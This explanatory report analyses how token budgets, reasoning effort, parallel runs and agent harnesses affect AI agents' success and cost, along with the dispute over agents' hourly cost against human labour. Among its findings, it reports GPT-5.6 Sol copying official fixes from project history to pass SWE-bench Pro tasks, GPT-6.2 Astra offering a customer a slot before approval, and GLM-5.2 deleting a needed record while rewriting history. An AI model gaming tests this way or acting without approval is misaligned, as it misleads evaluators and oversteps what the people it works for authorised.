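| Cyber CTFs | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| FrontierMath | +63 | No clear change | +61 |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | No clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | No clear change |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

The efficiency column could understate the savings, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. On the Terminal-Bench tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used 39% fewer output tokens than the oldest, compared with 33% in the table. On the Cyber CTFs, the same restriction reduced the savings from 75% to 60%.

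An operator deciding whether to raise a budget needs to know whether newer models gain more from each additional token. On the Cyber CTFs, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, success rose faster with tokens in newer models, once they had begun to solve tasks. On the other three benchmarks, there was little relationship between how new a model was and how fast its success rose with tokens.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more cautious account. In its data, the largest useful budget grows over time, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Both analyses support giving newer models larger budgets, but AISI's broader claim in July, that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains, is well supported for only some kinds of task. AISI also notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors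 on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Most results for late-2026 models compare models rather than token budgets. In December AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated company network described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed the exercise in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The gain between generations is large, but these results don't show how much of the success depended on the token budget.

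High token use can also be a sign that an agent is using its budget poorly. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, reports an average score of 0.748 for GPT-6 Astra with 11.2 million tokens per task and 0.478 for GLM-5.3 with 34.5 million. OpenAI's models finished small circuits quickly and worked longer on large ones. Several openly available models had already used many tokens on the small circuits, so they had less room to increase their effort on the large ones.

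### Second answers and who can judge them

Long runs help partly because they let an agent answer again. McFadyen and colleagues found that the best result reached later in the run beat the first answer by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points if the agent was told whether it was right and 9.3 if it wasn't. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench, agents with feedback achieved 90% of their gain within five answers, while those without it took 14.

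Few people who ask an expert-level question have an answer key that can reject wrong answers. But a programmer with a good test suite has something similar to oracle feedback, so the larger gains are realistic for them.

Even the runs without feedback get some help, because each is scored on its best answer, while an ordinary user receives only the last one. A small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues suggests that a language model can recover much of the difference in score on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers. Their conclusions about long and parallel runs also held when they scored only the first or last answer.

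### One long run or several short ones

An operator with 10 million tokens can use them on one run or on ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
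| SWE-bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |

By the earlier estimate, a single run with 1 million tokens succeeds about 53% of the time on Terminal-Bench. With a perfect verifier, nine more runs of the same length would add 19 percentage points, while extending the first run to 10 million tokens would add 13. At smaller total budgets, a single run is better than ten shorter ones, because each of the ten would stop before making enough progress. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write formally verified programs, also finds that the best division between turns and attempts depends on the total budget.

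Separate runs have less of an advantage with newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Opus 4.6 also did worse this way on Terminal-Bench. These models apparently make better use of what they learn during a run, which is lost when they start again.

The 28-point advantage on HealthBench is probably too large. A language model grades the answers, and its scores typically differed from those of two stronger graders by about 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. A task counts as solved if any of ten runs passes, so scores that are too high raise the success rate more than scores that are too low reduce it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are too high about as often as too low, but that applies to averages. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, an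 answer worth 0.20 would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time. The errors tend to recur on the same questions, so the real distortion is smaller. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since its grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

When runs get much longer, starting fresh eventually works better again. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster or packing shapes into a small space. These problems have no final correct answer, but a program can score every attempt. The researchers compared the best solutions found at different budgets and converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

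This scale gives a precise standard for repeated attempts. Among n + m independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with odds of n to m. The difference in rating is

400 × log₁₀(n/m),

and ten times as many attempts always gain 400 points, whatever the problem. An agent that gains more than this from ten times the tokens is making good use of its earlier work. One that gains less would do better to start again.

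Several agents beat the standard at first, but in the combined results all four were below it at the largest budgets. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach, which then becomes increasingly hard to abandon. The best human contestants on similar problems improved more with each successive doubling of contest time.

On one packing problem, the agent fell below the standard after 38 million tokens. Dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten sessions by 355 points. Liu and colleagues say that a rule that divides the total budget by 38 million and rounds down predicts three sessions, but the calculation gives two. Three sessions were still the best of the six divisions they tested. To use the rule, an operator would need to know in advance when the agent will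 fall below the standard, and that point differed between problems.

### The same gain measured in human time

AISI's July analysis offers another way to judge a larger budget. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI found the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had succeeded, and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship followed a power law,

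tokens ∝ (human time)^a,

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. This exponent is a better guide than AISI's illustration of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. Taken literally, those figures rise much faster than the law allows.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the extra compute that larger tasks need from extra compute spent on a task of the same size. A person also costs twice as much for two days of work as for one. An agent with a fixed budget will tend to run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

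The points vary widely around the trend, and the data cover only two fields. The method may also exaggerate the exponent, because agents have succeeded less often on long tasks, so there are fewer successful runs to search for one that used few tokens.

AISI then estimated the time horizon of the best models on its cybersecurity tasks, here at an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The power law predicts a horizon at least 20 times as long if tokens are the only constraint, so the sevenfold increase suggests that many of the remaining failures have other causes.

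The same increase in an agent's time horizon can raise its success rate by a lot or a little, depending on how long the benchmark's tasks are. Using 20 times the tokens to extend the horizon sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours, would add about 21 points on a benchmark whose tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to one week, because about 21% of those tasks fall in that range. That is about 16 points per tenfold increase in tokens. On a benchmark with only 5% of its tasks in that range, the same extension would add about five points.

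The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, AISI's estimated trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's news report on the July analysis puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. For an operator, the value of a larger budget depends on the length of the work. It may add little to jobs that take a person a few minutes, but a job that takes a person two days may be impossible without it.

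## What more reasoning and longer runs have bought

A token budget only sets a maximum, and many agents stop well before they reach it. A higher reasoning effort makes an agent use more tokens from the first turn, whether or not the task needs them. In studies from late 2026 that changed only the effort setting, the gains ranged from zero to 26 percentage points.

### From no reasoning to maximum reasoning

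In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the model Kimi-K3 at four effort levels on the same tasks in customer service, software repair and general tool use. They chose it because it shows its full reasoning, which most providers hide.

| Step | Change in output tokens | Success rate | Added tokens on tasks with the same outcome | Added tokens on failures that became successes |
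|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to Low | −1.48 million | Slight rise | | |
| Low to High | +0.99 million | 69.7% to 78.4% | 69% | 27% |
| High to Max | +0.80 million | No measurable gain | 81% | 12% |

The small remainder went to tasks that the agent solved at the lower level but failed at the higher one. The net gain from Low to High was 8.7 points, but newly solved tasks took 27% of the extra tokens, apparently more than an equal split would have given them. The step to Max was less well targeted. Max cost 1.62 times as much as High on tasks that Kimi-K3 solved at both levels.

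Turning reasoning off did not save money. Without private reasoning, Kimi-K3 worked things out in its visible responses and tool calls, which contained about 12 times as many tokens as at Low on the retail and software tasks. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, a comparison of effort settings in eight models. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much.

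### Why most of the extra reasoning wasn't waste

Zeng and colleagues define waste as generated text that someone could remove without losing useful work. They had a language model read each complete run and mark four kinds: restating what is already in the context, fetching the same information twice, padding, and detours, which are exploration that turned out to be unnecessary. They count detours separately because the exploration may have been reasonable at the time, and they call the other three kinds strict waste. Across all the models they tested, about 18% of output tokens were waste, most of it detours.

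They tested these judgements by deleting the marked text. In the first test, they stopped runs partway, deleted the strict waste up to that point and let the agent continue. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rate did not change at any of the three stopping points. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, deleting the waste after the first turn lowered the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks that had succeeded now failed, and none that had failed now succeeded. Deleting it after the second or third turn did no harm. Some of the text marked as waste at the start of a run therefore seems to have been useful, perhaps as a plan.

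The second test sampled the agent's next action 16 times with the marked reasoning and 16 times without it. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting the marked reasoning significantly changed the range of actions on 3.0% of turns. That is no more than a test at the 5% level would flag by chance, although pooling the turns revealed a very small effect. On MCP-Atlas, the same deletion significantly changed the range of actions on 10.5% of turns. Deleting all earlier reasoning did so on 25.0% of turns on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas.

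In the third test, a judge removed restatement and padding from the reasoning while the agent worked, and the model then chose its action based on what was left. This cut the reasoning by 41% on SWE-bench Verified, where success rose from 89.0% to 89.5%, and by 46% on MCP-Atlas, where it fell from 65.0% to 62.3%. Without any reasoning, success fell to 73.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 56.0% on MCP-Atlas. The pruning didn't save the cost of generating the deleted text, since the model had already written it.

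At Max, Kimi-K3 wrote 6.6 times as much reasoning per run as at Low, and the judge classed 66% of it as not waste. That 66% alone is about 4.4 times the total reasoning at Low. Max still had no higher success rate than High, which is possible because the judge assesses whether a passage did useful work, while the success rate depends on whether that work changed the result. Retesting a correct fix is sensible if it is still uncertain whether the fix works, but it can't produce another success. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of reasoning spent on checking results grew more than that of any other activity as effort increased.

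The same limitation is clearer in an experiment where agents had no internet access. They kept trying to install software they couldn't download and produced much more output than usual, but the measured share of waste fell because each new attempt looked reasonable by itself. The waste share also tended to be highest early in a run, so a limit that cuts reasoning short would mostly remove the later, more useful part.

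### Where the highest effort still pays

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) found much larger gains on office work. Each agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with language models playing its colleagues. The tasks are technically easy, such as updating a schedule or writing to a customer, but the agent has to know whose approval it needs and what it may disclose. A run passes only if it meets all of the task's checks.

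Barres and colleagues ran nine models at two effort levels, with three runs on each of 100 tasks. The table shows six of the models. The last column is the added cost per run divided by the reported gain in success rate.

| Model and effort | Pass rate | Cost per run | Cost per passing run | Cost per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low to max | 20.2% to 47.0% | $0.33 to $2.55 | $1.63 to $5.43 | $8 |
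| GPT-6.2 Astra, low to max | 55.1% to 68.2% | $0.43 to $2.28 | $0.78 to $3.34 | $14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high | 48.0% to 55.3% | $1.01 to $1.38 | $2.10 to $2.50 | $5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low to max | 48.7% to 57.3% | $1.05 to $7.54 | $2.16 to $13.16 | $75 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low to max | 43.7% to 50.0% | $1.70 to $7.33 | $3.89 to $14.67 | $89 |
| Kimi K3.1, low to max | 13.8% to 18.2% | $0.30 to $0.69 | $2.17 to $3.79 | $9 |

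On the tasks that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5.5 gained 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra gained 13.5, the only two statistically significant gains. The other seven models gained between 1.7 and 8.7 points, and the cost per extra success for any one of them is very uncertain. Still, all nine models did better at the higher effort setting, which would happen less than 1% of the time if effort made no difference. More effort probably helps most of these models by a few points, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm it for each one.

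An operator who can change models has a better option than paying $8 for each extra success with Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort passed 55.1% of the time for $0.43, costing less and succeeding more often than Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Switching from Opus 5.5 at low effort to GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort costs about 29 cents per extra success.

### Which tasks reward more effort

The two studies' results differ partly because they compare different effort levels. Barres and colleagues went straight from low to maximum effort, while Zeng and colleagues saw no gain from the last step, from High to Max. The studies also tested different models. Kimi K3.1, a later version of the model that Zeng and colleagues tested, gained only 4.3 points on CoworkerBench, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

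Models also differ in how much they reason at the low setting. Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 751 reasoning tokens per run and took 16 turns at low effort, compared with 42,737 tokens and 47 turns at maximum effort. Barres and colleagues found that the models whose reasoning grew most tended to gain most. However, the amount of reasoning is a poor guide to success rate when comparing different models. GPT-6.2 Astra at low effort averaged six reasoning tokens per run and passed about as often as Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, which averaged 41,299.

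Extra effort helps most where agents fail by leaving things undone. On CoworkerBench, it cut failures by 30% on checks that required an action, such as telling a colleague about a change, but by only 10% on checks that forbade one, such as revealing a confidence. In two of three runs of one task, GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, a mistake that further reasoning can't undo.

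Small improvements also compound when a task has many requirements. CoworkerBench tasks have about six checks each. If an agent passes each check independently 90% of the time, it passes all six 53% of the time. At 93% per check, it passes all six 65% of the time.

Finally, extra compute can raise the success rate only if the task leaves room for improvement. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on two software tasks at five effort levels. The scores were identical at every level, although the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest on one of the tasks. The agent already had full marks at the default setting, so the test could not have shown any gain from higher effort.

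When an agent has room to improve, more reasoning can raise its success rate without using more tokens per solved task. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a tool-use benchmark with five tasks in a row, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 3.4 tasks at its lowest effort and all five at its highest. It used about 1,600 output tokens per solved task at every level, because the extra reasoning helped it avoid failed searches. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at low effort, with 13,274 against 9,741 at medium.

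### Gains from looking up the answer

More reasoning effort can also raise a score by helping an agent find the official fix. Sun, Kwon and colleagues tested this on 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose original environment can include the project's later history, which contains the fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at "xhigh". At xhigh, it copied the fix for one bug it had solved by itself with reasoning off, and doing so cost about five times as much.

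The researchers then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tasks again. On average across the eight models, going from the lowest reasoning level to the highest added about 26 points in the original environment and about 8 in the corrected one, so about two thirds of the gain disappeared when the agents could no longer easily copy the answer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain fell from 15.9 points to zero. For Claude Sonnet 5, a gain of 25 points became a loss of 7. The figures for single models are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks. The scoring in both environments also counts any success that costs over $5 as a failure, which works against high reasoning levels.

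A new bug has no official fix to find, so the corrected figures are the better guide for operators. CoworkerBench is less prone to this problem because its tasks are set in invented companies.

### Successes that disappear at higher effort

A model can fail tasks at a higher effort setting that it solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at xhigh. It solved eight tasks only at high and five only at xhigh. Sun, Kwon and colleagues found some losses of this kind between the lowest and highest settings for all eight models.

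Chance alone produces such losses, because the researchers ran each agent task only once per level. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task at either level will solve it at the lower level and fail it at the higher one a quarter of the time. A split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur by chance 58% of the time, so the result gives almost no evidence that xhigh is worse.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues repeated the analysis with public results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per task at each level. A task now counted as lost only if at least one run succeeded at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when moving from high to xhigh. But four runs are too few to remove the effect of chance. A task with a 20% success rate at both levels has a 24% chance of being counted as lost. They conclude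 that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance.

Higher effort may still make failure more likely on some tasks. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 rewrote the history of a software project while removing sensitive data from it, and deleted a record that the tests required. Its run at lower effort passed. Slower work can also run into a time limit, which earlier accounted for more than half of the failures on Terminal-Bench. Confirming that higher effort hurts on a particular task would require many runs at both effort levels. A success at low effort doesn't guarantee one at high effort, which matters to operators who raise the effort level after a failure.

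The often-cited result against high effort in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The study compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. In fact, accuracy was either lower or unchanged in 21 of the 36, which is about what chance would produce if effort had no effect. For the Anthropic models, the study compared no reasoning with a single setting of 4,096 tokens. The result shows that more reasoning didn't reliably help the models of 2025, but it is weak evidence about the models and effort levels available now.

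The evidence that higher effort costs more on easy tasks is much firmer. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh. The number of model calls roughly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.4, and re-reading the longer history accounted for almost half of the added cost. On DeepSWE, where runs were repeated, the same change in effort made tasks that the model could already solve about four times as expensive. The difference may be larger for a user who has to wait. Sun, Kwon and colleagues put the full cost at xhigh on the SWE-bench Pro tasks at $4.62 per task if the user does nothing else while waiting and their time is valued at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage.

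### Why long runs fail more often

Some researchers leave the settings alone and compare runs that happened to differ in cost. Bai and colleagues ranked each agent's four runs on a software task from cheapest to most expensive. The second-cheapest runs succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two more expensive groups did no better. When they ranked the runs by output tokens alone, accuracy fell among the runs that used the most. Agents also repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more in the expensive runs.

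*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Stopping early could save money, as the paper suggests, but this finding doesn't show that the extra length caused the failures.

Failure can make a run long, because an agent usually stops once it believes it has succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding the fix on each turn and a limit of 50 turns. It succeeds 92% of the time. Its successful runs last 16 turns on average and its failed runs all last 50, so nearly all the runs that reach the limit are failures. Each additional turn still raises the chance of success, and cutting the limit to 16 turns would lower the success rate to 56%.

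Difficulty is another explanation, since hard tasks take longer and fail more often. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) controlled for difficulty by comparing 19 agents on 416 tasks that some of them solved and others didn't. The pattern then reversed, with successful runs 10% longer than failed runs on the same task. This doesn't show that length causes success, because the agents that worked longer may have been better.

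The comparison by Bai and colleagues avoids both problems by holding the task and the agent fixed, but it still ranks runs by their final cost. An agent that takes a wrong turn will search the same files repeatedly, which raises the cost, and is also less likely to succeed. The most expensive group will therefore contain many runs that had already gone wrong, and the cheapest may contain some that gave up too early. Accuracy would then peak in the middle even if spending more never made a run less likely to succeed.

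*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of failed software repairs, separates these cases. In 29.1% of the failures due to poor edits, the agent thrashed, making confused and repeated changes. These runs were long, probably because of the thrashing. In another 10.6%, the agent reached a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it. Continuing to work did cause harm in these runs, but this kind of failure was equally common in short and long runs.

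The same caution applies to behaviour that correlates with success. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that explicitly checked their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. However, an agent with a working solution has more to check. When Sun, Kwon and colleagues raised Claude Sonnet 5's effort setting on Terminal-Bench, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both settings, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. The extra checking did not change the result in either group.

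Experiments that set the effort or budget in advance avoid these problems because the spending can't be a result of how the run went. They are better evidence for deciding how much to spend. They generally show that gains shrink as spending grows, with little proof that spending more does harm.

Token use on failed tasks shows that agents are bad at giving up. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens per task on 100 tasks that all eight of their models failed than on tasks that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than 500,000. Some of the failed tasks were probably faulty, given what later audits of SWE-bench Verified found.

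### The harness as a source of cost

The choice of harness can change the cost of a run as much as the effort setting does. Kapoor and colleagues report that on a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. But the agents used different models as well as different harnesses, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone.

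*What Does a Harness Buy?* compared three harnesses while keeping the model fixed. Depending on the model, the most expensive harness cost anywhere from less than 10% more per run than the cheapest to three or four times as much. Spending more didn't reliably raise the success rate. Some differences came from limits built into the harness. In 52 runs on one set of tasks, Claude Code cut off the model's responses at its maximum length and had to prompt the model to continue.

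The instructions and tool definitions that a harness sends with every call explain only part of this. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, they total about 12,800 tokens in Claude Code, 11,400 in Codex and 240 in a bare harness with a single tool. At the cached rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, re-reading them over 100 turns costs about 51 cents with Claude Code and one cent with the bare harness. The 100-turn run in the first section cost about $8, so larger differences between harnesses must come mainly from what the agent does.

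Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at one effort level in five harnesses and found that it could write more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another on the same tasks. They traced some of the waste to faults in the harnesses. Three harnesses started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused repeated errors and retries. One harness offered the model a time limit that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. The number of tools a harness offered poorly predicted how much it wasted.

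Other waste came from the model. On software tasks, Kimi-K3 often wrote out what it remembered as the project's original fix and then abandoned it. It did this about equally often in every harness, so an operator would need a different model or different training to stop it.

A better harness can raise success while using fewer tokens. *HarnessBridge* (2026) trained a controller to manage the exchange between model and environment, then tested it with two small models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Compared with the standard Terminus-2 harness, success rose by 11.2 and 8.4 percentage points, while token use fell by 42.4% and 77.0%. Even with the controller, the two models failed about 66% and 79% of the tasks, so a frontier model might gain less.

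The harness also affects how much an operator can save by lowering the effort. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) applied the same method of controlling effort to Claude Sonnet 5 on the same tasks in two harnesses. The method cut costs much more in DeepSeek's harness than in Claude Code. An effort setting that is good value in one harness may therefore be poor value in another, so an operator who changes harness needs to retest the settings.

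## Whether the best performance is becoming less affordable

METR's time horizons have become a common measure of progress in AI agents, and AISI's results showed that a larger budget can make a horizon several times longer. Some of the recorded progress might therefore come from spending more on each task. Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that there was moderate evidence for this, and that the best agents might be getting less competitive with human labour. But in 2026 a critic on an online forum used METR's public data to argue that successful agent work costs about 3% as much as human work, and that this share isn't rising.

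### Cost per hour of human work

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The horizon is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, not the hours the agent takes. Claude Opus 4.1 had a two-hour horizon, so its hourly cost was half the cost of running it on a two-hour task. If horizons and the cost of these tasks both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same and agents remain equally competitive with people. The newest agents become less competitive if costs grow faster than horizons.

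To work out this figure, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with spending per task. METR's total spending on its tests wouldn't provide it, because METR wants to know the best a model can do. It lets agents run until their performance levels off, and sometimes spends many times more than it needs to reach that point. The hourly cost is the budget per task divided by the horizon in hours. Because both of the chart's axes are logarithmic, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

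On each model's curve, Ord marked a sweet spot, where the cheapest of these lines just touches the curve. The hourly cost is lowest there, and 10% more spending buys 10% more horizon. Past that point, the horizon grows more slowly than spending. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending buys only 1% more horizon. At that rate, doubling the budget would lengthen the horizon by 7%, and each added hour of horizon costs ten times the average hour. He acknowledges that the 1% threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

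A human software engineer cost at least $120 an hour on this chart. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs were much higher further along the curves. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its plateau began. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or about $525 for a task it would fail half the time.

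GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Raising the budget per task about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, therefore made the horizon 2.7 times as long. The average cost on two-hour tasks matched the human rate of about $120 an hour, but the additional 75 minutes cost about $184 an hour.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and saturation points. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounts for part of METR's trend. If so, practical uses of agents will fall further behind the horizons METR reports.

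He was cautious about the figures for OpenAI's models, because METR had estimated their costs from those of the older o1. He suspected the true costs were several times lower. If they were a third of the estimates, o3 would cost $117 an hour at its full horizon, just under the human rate, and $13 at its sweet spot, still more than 30 times as much as Grok 4. Some models also gave no answer until their budget had almost run out, so they could be making progress even where their curves looked flat.

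The evidence that hourly cost has risen over time is indirect, because Ord compared hourly cost with horizon length across a small set of models and did not plot it against release date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, and Grok 4, released in 2025, had the same lowest hourly cost.

### What successful runs cost

For each successful run, the critic divided the run's estimated price by what a person would have cost on the same task. The critic then took, for each model, the runs on tasks between about 20% shorter and 30% longer than that model's 50% horizon. The median ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, or $3.60 per hour of human work if a person costs $120 an hour. It showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

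A second test checked whether expensive successes on long tasks were raising the horizons. But among successful runs, the cost ratio fell as tasks got longer. Agents may complete only the long tasks that happen to be cheap, so the critic doesn't conclude that they are more efficient on long tasks.

The third test limited spending. The critic defined an affordable horizon as the longest task on which an agent has at least a 50% chance of succeeding without exceeding a given share of the human cost. The critic estimated this chance for each task length by multiplying the chance of success by the chance that a success stays within the limit. The affordable horizon of the best models doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no limit.

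### Why the two hourly costs differ

The critic's main objection is that Ord divided the wrong cost by the horizon. METR's chart shows the horizon at each budget, counting any run unfinished within that budget as a failure. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so a success on an eight-hour task can raise the estimated horizon of an agent with a two-hour horizon. The budget must cover that eight-hour task, but Ord's method divides it by two hours.

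Suppose an agent has a budget of $20 per task and a horizon of two hours. Its successful runs cost $1 on two-hour tasks and $20 on eight-hour tasks, which is $0.50 and $2.50 per hour of human work. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives $10 per hour, which is more than the successful runs cost per hour at either task length.

In the critic's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task. As the budget rose above $10, its horizon grew from about 2 hours to 3.5, mostly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The critic estimates that Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median for successful tasks near the horizon, depending on the model. Because the error varies this much between models, it could create a trend or hide one.

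The $10 figure in the example does describe some real spending. If an agent works on a task that would take a person two hours and fails after using its whole budget, the operator has spent $20 and the task still needs doing. A calculation based only on successful runs leaves out that $20.

### Counting the failures

At the 50% horizon, an agent fails once for each success on average. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, counting them raises the cost per success from 3% of human cost to 6%. If they cost ten times as much, it rises to 33%. Failed runs would have to cost about 32 times as much as successful ones for the agent to cost as much as a person.

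The critic repeated the analysis with failures included. This raised the median cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but changed it little for most other models. The ratios still showed no upward trend. However, a few very expensive failures may barely affect a median, and earlier evidence showed that a small share of runs can account for most of a bill.

Successful runs are also unrepresentative, because an agent is more likely to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length. This bias is smaller at the 80% horizon, where agents complete most tasks. Costs there stayed below human costs and again showed no upward trend, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive than the other models.

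The spending limits remove much of the objection about failures. Suppose an operator stops every run when it reaches 1/32 of the human cost. At the affordable horizon, half the runs succeed, so each success takes two runs on average and costs at most 1/16 of the human cost, including failures. For a two-hour task at $120 an hour, that is at most $15.

This requires the operator to know roughly how long a person would take to do the task and to recognise which runs succeeded. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each result, the two checks needed per success cost $60, four times as much as the agent. The total of $75 is still less than a third of the $240 a person would charge to do the task.

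The 3% figure is approximate. The critic estimated costs from total token counts and the simple average of each model's input and output prices, after checking the method against a few tasks whose exact cost METR had recorded. The models also ran in different harnesses. Some of the errors overstate how much agents need to spend, because METR's agents were not trying to save money and could probably have solved some tasks for less.

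### The typical success and the last one gained

The critic's figures are better evidence about the cost of ordinary agent work because they cover more models, include newer ones and come from estimated costs of actual runs. Ord's upward trend depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, the models whose costs METR had approximated. But a typical success can be cheap even when the last successes gained by raising the budget are very expensive.

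In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 100 tasks with a budget of $10 each. Sixty runs succeed within the budget, most of them for about $1, and the other 40 reach the limit and fail. When the operator raises the limit to $100, five of the 40 succeed for $50 each, and 35 use the full $100 and fail. The extra spending is $3,350, or $670 per added success, while the median successful run still costs about $1. Nearly all the extra money goes to runs that fail at either budget. The extra spending may still be reasonable, since a person at $120 an hour would charge $960 for an eight-hour task.

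A company deciding whether agents can take over its routine work mainly needs to know the average cost per success, including the cost of failed runs. The marginal cost is more relevant to someone who wants to know what it took to reach a record horizon, because METR lets its agents keep spending until they stop improving. Neither Ord nor the critic calculates the marginal cost directly, which would require the additional spending on all runs, successful and failed, at each increase in the budget. METR's expenditure horizon comes closer to a fair comparison with people because it gives the agent and the human the same budget.

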